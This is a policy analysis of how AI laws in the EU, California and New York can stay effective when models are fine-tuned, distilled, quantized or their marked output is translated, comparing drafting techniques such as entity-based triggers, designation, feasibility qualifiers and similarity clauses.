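Developers are the obvious candidates for legal duties because some steps can only be taken before anyone copies the model. Developers choose the training data, can train a watermark into the weights, and can test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls them the first line of defence for this reason. Few seem to test the effects of fine-tuning voluntarily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

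The objection is that developers can't control what others do with a model after its release. O'Brien and colleagues note that the risk depends partly on other people's resources and goals, and *Beyond the Binary* concedes that built-in safeguards are at an early stage and technically demanding. Holding developers responsible for every modified copy could end open releases without making the remaining models safe. This is a strong argument against requiring a mark or safeguard that nobody can remove, but it doesn't excuse developers from testing common modifications and publishing the results. Imperfect safeguards also have some value because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or motivation to remove them.

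Hosting platforms can reach far more modified models than any one developer can. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 modified models on Hugging Face. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's amendment AB 853, as passed in 2025, forbids sites that offer weights or source code for download from knowingly providing a generative AI system that lacks the required disclosures. SB 1000 may have changed this duty too.

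A platform could check for a faded watermark more easily than a reader can. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, Xue and colleagues' detector found the mark in only 17% of texts, so a reader with a single text probably couldn't tell whether the model was marked. But a platform could have the model write 100 texts, and would expect about 17 positive results if the model was marked and one if it wasn't. The platform could then tell the uploader that the mark had weakened, and perhaps trace a poorly documented model back to its source.

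A platform would need the developer's detector to test a model for its watermark, and no detector would help with models that never had one. The platform also can't see how people use a model after downloading it, and they can share the files elsewhere. If the law applies only to what a platform does "knowingly", a platform that never tests its models may escape responsibility. But requiring platforms to test every model could burden small non-commercial sites and lead them to delete harmless research models. Checking only the most downloaded models on the largest sites would avoid much of that harm.

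Those who modify a model know what they changed and can test the result, and EU law already requires some of them to mark the system's output. If a company modifies an existing AI system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name, the Commission treats the company as the provider of a new system. This applies however little compute the modification used, so even $5 of fine-tuning can make a company responsible for marking.

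For model safety, the one-third rule exempts almost all of the same companies. Under the rule, a company could train O'Brien and colleagues' model on about 183 billion more tokens, over 600 times as many as they used to test its safeguards, without becoming the provider of a new model. No one has shown that the safeguards hold through anywhere near that much training.

Duties on people who modify models are hard to meet and enforce because there are so many modifiers, often anonymous and with little money. A student who merges two models can't run a full safety evaluation, and a regulator may never find someone who publishes under a pseudonym. These problems are smaller for a business that offers a modified model to the public, because it has customers, income and a legal address. Such a business can mark its output and run a short refusal test even without access to the original developer's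 detector. Neither duty would apply to a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model and uses it only at home.

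## Which ways of drafting make a rule harder to break?

Rules that depend on facts about a company hold up best when models change, because fine-tuning, distillation and quantization don't alter a company's revenue or research budget. But these rules miss small firms with capable models, so lawmakers who want to reach those firms also need a way to designate individual models. Neither kind of rule restores a mark that translation has removed from a text. Rules that require marks are hard to draft because they must excuse companies from doing what none of them can do yet, without also excusing them from what they would merely prefer not to do.

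### Entity-based triggers

An entity-based rule applies because of a fact about the company, not about one model. California's SB 53 is partly entity-based. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figure.

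Under the text published by AGORA, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A company therefore can't avoid the duties by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales. Using last year's revenue lets a company know on 1 January whether it counts as large, but a developer whose revenue grows from $400 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 won't have the duties of large developers until 2028.

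The revenue test only narrows SB 53. It applies to companies that have already trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. If a large developer distils its flagship model into a student with 8 billion parameters, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student, because the student isn't a frontier model. The revenue test therefore doesn't stop distillation from defeating the rule.

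*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes a fuller version. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, so they could cover the small student model as well as the flagship.

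One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models compares drugs with banking. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory usually doesn't make that drug more dangerous, so regulators can assess the product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks, since they keep changing their models and the systems around them after release.

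Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might run dozens of small models together, each far below the compute threshold, or fail to protect a training method that a foreign government could steal. A law that regulates only individual models would cover neither risk.

The approach also makes it less important to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report regularly on its models' major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether it calls the result a new model, an update or a new product, so a quantized or fine-tuned version would need no separate legal status.

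The choice between revenue and research spending matters, as four invented companies show.

| Company | Large-developer duties under SB 53 | Trigger of $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a model above 10^26 operations, $5 billion in research spending and no sales | No | Yes |
| Developer with $2 billion each in sales and research spending, which distils its own frontier model | Yes, but the transparency report doesn't cover the student | Yes, and the duties can cover the student |
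| Retailer with $50 billion in sales, which fine-tunes a downloaded model for $10,000 | Probably not | No |
| Start-up that spends $6 million distilling an open-weight model | No | No |

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its research among several firms. Banking and employment law, for example, already let courts and regulators treat firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so a regulator would probably notice the split.

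The start-up in the last row is a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest companies. They suggest a separate set of entity rules if a manageable number of smaller firms build the dangerous systems, but doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They also recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit that they have no very good answer to the wider question.

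Lowering the dollar figure wouldn't help much. A $5 million threshold would cover the start-up, but also many companies whose models pose little danger. Entity-based triggers are therefore inadequate as the only trigger for safety duties, but they are probably still the best way to cover everything a large developer does with its own models.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

The EU's AI Act lets officials make exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the most advanced capabilities, but the provider can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

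*Article 52* allows the European Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the size or quality of the training data and the number of business and end users, according to the recital reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, but it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

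These criteria can cover changes that don't affect a model's compute count. Suppose a distilled student has a compute count of 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. Its provider then connects it to web browsers and payment systems, and 40,000 European businesses sign up. The Commission could cite the tools and users in deciding that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider's systemic-risk duties would begin when the provider learned of the decision.

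Removing a model's designation takes longer. The provider must wait at least six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. This helps the maker of a heavily pruned model, because pruning makes the model less capable but leaves its compute count high. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the provider should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The guidelines also require a provider whose argument succeeds to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. This is good drafting because it ties the exemption to the reason for granting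 it. A provider that later uses reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable, for example, can't keep relying on the old exemption.

Discretion requires staff, however. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. If one person spent a working day on each of the roughly 200,000 modified models that Gloaguen and colleagues counted on Hugging Face, the unit would need about 25 years to get through them. In practice it would examine only a few, probably chosen by a proxy such as downloads or benchmark scores.

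Designation also has to place the duties on a provider, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model with less than a third of the original compute usually doesn't count as one. Before it could place the duties on such a company, the Commission would have to show that the change was significant despite the small amount of compute.

A trigger that depends on a model's observed abilities can also discourage developers from investigating or disclosing dangerous properties, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, because doing so could bring them under the law. The EU reduces this problem because its officials have been able to demand access to models since 2 August 2026, so they don't have to rely only on what a company volunteers.

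There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. It appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, ten months after the systemic-risk duties began. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the panel contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. It also describes a briefing on the first enforcement actions, but mentions no alert or designation. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

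Companies also have little guidance on how the Commission would decide. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal document listed further rules on the designation criteria among the lower-priority tasks for 2026. Until the Commission publishes such rules or makes some decisions, a company below the threshold can't easily predict whether it will face designation.

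An American federal agency with similar powers might have more trouble in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and that they now expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Congress would therefore need to write the power to designate models, and its limits, into the statute.

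### Powers to update the rule

Designating a model changes only that model's status. The Commission can change the rule for all models by amending the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then normally have three months to object.

The Commission has not yet used this power to set a new threshold. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states that September on updating the figure, while France and Germany wanted to raise it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists the review among the Commission's priorities. By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold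 in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it grew about sevenfold between July 2025 and December 2026. The delay therefore mainly burdened companies whose models are no longer near the frontier.

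California's procedure has more steps. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, which must then pass a bill. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. If legislators adopted them that autumn under the ordinary timetable, the new definitions would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. An urgent bill could be faster, as SB 1000 was for marking.

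New York gave an office in its Department of Financial Services the power to issue regulations under the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Regulations normally can't contradict the statute, so the office probably couldn't replace the 10^26 figure. But it could settle some questions about routine changes, such as whether computation used to generate training data counts toward that figure.

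Even a fast update can't fix a proxy that ranks models in the wrong order. DeepSeek's R1-Zero far outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a mathematics competition, though it used roughly a tenth of the training compute. No compute threshold could therefore cover R1-Zero and leave out Llama. Raising the threshold, as France and Germany wanted, exempts outdated models but also makes it easier for distilled ones to stay below it.

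A relative definition avoids some of this work. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes over time and depends on risk-related capabilities.

Such a definition would cover a strong student model whatever its compute count. But for some dangers, it needs a fixed threshold of ability as well as a comparison with the frontier. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one, even if it no longer counts as one of the most advanced.

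Updating works better for lists, because a single update can fix an omission. If the EU's marking code added one-way translation to the operations that marks must withstand, and fine-tuning for marks in model weights, companies that sign the code would know what to test.

### "As far as technically feasible"

The EU, California and India all limit their marking duties to what is technically feasible, which keeps the law workable when the technology fails. Without that limit, a duty to mark text so that the mark survives every translation would force providers to break the law or withdraw their products. A court might also strike down the whole duty as disproportionate, including the parts that providers could meet.

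The duty could shrink to whatever companies already do, because the Commission's guidelines tie it to accepted good practice, which companies largely create themselves. If no company puts a translation-resistant watermark into a product, such watermarks don't become accepted practice, and each company can keep arguing that the law doesn't require them.

An American court rejected a similar argument in 1932, in a case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*. Two tugs without working radio receivers had missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful, available device.

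Lawmakers could apply the same reasoning by measuring feasibility against the best product on the market instead of a typical one. Suppose three commercial watermarks remain detectable in 20%, 30% and 60% of paraphrased texts. Under a rule based on typical practice, 30% might be acceptable, while a rule based on the best product would require close to 60%. The stricter rule would cost more to follow and could make every provider dependent on one supplier, so it would need exceptions for cases where the best product is too expensive or its patents are unavailable.

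A less burdensome safeguard is to require any provider that relies on the feasibility qualifier to publish its detection rate after each listed operation and name the alternatives it tested. Regulators and competitors could then challenge a claim that no better method exists. This would require little beyond the tests that signatories of the EU code already have to run.

A law that excuses companies from a duty when it isn't technically feasible can also impose a substitute duty. For example, if a watermark can't survive translation, the law could require the translation service to tell readers when it detects a watermark in the input. Translation services would need access to other companies' detectors, though, and would sometimes wrongly label human writing.

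### Similarity clauses

A similarity clause extends a rule to things that closely resemble those it lists. The best-known American example is the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. Drug laws listed banned substances by name, so a chemist could alter a molecule slightly and sell a legal product with much the same effect. In response, the Act treated some unlisted substances as if they were in the most restricted category.

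Prosecutors generally have to establish three things under the Act:

- The substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two most restricted categories.
- It has a substantially similar or greater effect on the central nervous system, or the seller claims or intends that it does.
- Someone intended it for human consumption.

The Act doesn't define "substantially similar". In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), expert chemists disagreed about whether one drug met that description, and a federal court in Colorado held that the Act was too vague to apply to that drug.

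The Supreme Court considered the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold powders known as bath salts, labeled as not for human consumption. The Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know its legal status.

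McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew the substance's legal status. The Court disagreed, saying that the knowledge requirement it had described already reduces any vagueness. It sent the case back because the jury instructions had not fully reflected that requirement.

An AI law could similarly cover any model "substantially similar" to one already subject to safety duties. The models for comparison could come from the EU's list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish and keep current. The clause would work well for quantized copies and most fine-tuned ones, because they have nearly the same weights and abilities as the original. It would also cover a copy that had become more dangerous if the law added "or greater", as the Analogue Act does.

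A test of structure can miss distillation, because a student model can have a different architecture from its teacher and share none of its weights. If lawmakers dropped that test and compared only abilities, the rule would also cover models that other companies had developed independently. New York's repealed clause avoided this by requiring the smaller model to come from a frontier model as well as have similar abilities, but someone then has to prove where the smaller model got those abilities.

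Modified models also differ from drugs because their abilities depend on their tools, their prompts and how long they reason, whereas a molecule has one structure that any competent laboratory can identify. Models can also become outdated, while a dangerous drug stays dangerous. If the law compared every new model with a leading model from 2024, most ordinary models might soon be similar enough for the law to cover them.

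The most important difference is that the Supreme Court relied on the seller's knowledge to ease its concern about unclear wording, whereas a hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes usually doesn't know that this has weakened the model's refusals. A civil rule that applied regardless of what the hospital knew would lack the protection the Court relied on. Requiring knowledge would keep that protection but leave out most accidental changes.

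Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by presuming that a modified version is similar enough to the original to keep its status, unless its maker shows with a standard test that it differs in a relevant way. Small companies could ask the regulator for a ruling before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues have proposed measures for such a test but set no threshold, so regulators would first have to choose one.

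### Comparing the techniques

The matrix compares these techniques with two others, layered marking and safety margins around test scores. "Translation" means translating a model's output, and "no effect" means the technique doesn't address the problem.

| Technique | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Quantization | Translation | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered marking | Marks added by separate software survive; marks in the weights may fade | The student's provider must add its own marks | Marks usually survive | Fails for plain text unless the translator adds a mark | Cost of running and testing two systems |
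| Entity-based trigger covering all of a company's models | Holds for large developers, not for small outsiders | Same | Same | No effect | Misses small firms; may cover harmless work by large ones |
| Designation of individual models | Can work if officials notice the change and can identify a provider | Can bring in a capable student | Can cover a risky copy, if someone tests it | No effect | Little certainty; needs expert staff |
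| Rebuttable presumption | An exemption can end if abilities change | No effect on students below the threshold | Can release a much weaker copy | No effect | Time and evidence for each case |
| Power to update | Can clarify which changes count | A new compute figure still ranks models poorly | A new compute figure doesn't help | Can add translation to a list of tests | Delay; companies can't plan far ahead |
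| Feasibility qualifier | Excuses the loss of marks in weights | Excuses marks that don't pass to the student | Rarely needed | Excuses the loss of the mark | Duty may shrink to current practice |
| Similarity clause | Works for close copies | Fails if structure must match; over-reaches if it need not | Works | No effect | Disputes over what counts as similar |
| Safety margin | Covers expected gains in ability, not lost refusals | No effect unless someone tests the student | Covers small measurement errors | No effect | More models need a full assessment |

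The techniques for models complement one another. A law could use an entity-based trigger for the largest developers, a compute threshold to find other companies worth examining, and designation for capable models that both miss. Most firms could then check for themselves whether the law covers them, and officials would use their discretion only for the rest. This combination would still miss a small modified model that nobody had tested or reported.

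Almost none of the drafting techniques in the matrix solve the problem of translation, because most of them determine who has a duty. A better definition of the responsible company can't help a detector find a signal that translation has removed. Only a more robust watermark or a duty on the translator can address that problem.

### Is it enough to catch the ordinary case?

Every law misses some cases, and closing each gap makes the law more expensive and harder to understand. *Regulating the AI frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, lists simplicity and the automatic exemption of smaller developers among the advantages of compute thresholds. By the same reasoning, an inexpensive rule that covers most of the important models may be better than a complicated one that covers slightly more.

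Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous. A simple threshold selects 13 models, eight of them dangerous. A broad similarity clause selects 49, nine of them dangerous. The broader rule finds one more dangerous model but requires 36 more assessments. Those would take 720 business days of team time at 20 days each, the suggested minimum for most evaluations in the EU's safety code. The same teams might prevent more harm by thoroughly examining the 13 models that the threshold selects.

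Whether the 36 assessments are justified depends on what the missed model can do. If a labelling rule misses one photograph in ten, the other nine labels are still useful, but one missed model that gives practical help with a biological weapon could do enough damage to justify them all.

It also assumes that the share of missed cases stays the same. This is unlikely because companies use routine transformations to save money. If distillation keeps getting cheaper, more of the capable models will fall below a compute threshold. A rule that misses two of ten dangerous models today might miss six in a few years, even if nobody changes the law or tries to evade it.

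The losses are also uneven, which an average detection rate would not show. A text-marking rule may work for most English text that people copy unchanged but fail for nearly everything that people read in Tamil translation.

The argument is therefore convincing for documentation duties and for marks on images, where a single miss does limited harm. It is weaker for safety duties, where a simple rule is acceptable as a starting point if the regulator regularly tests a sample of the models the rule leaves out. Testing 20 models from below the threshold each year would cost far less than assessing all of them, and would show whether the rule still works in ordinary cases.
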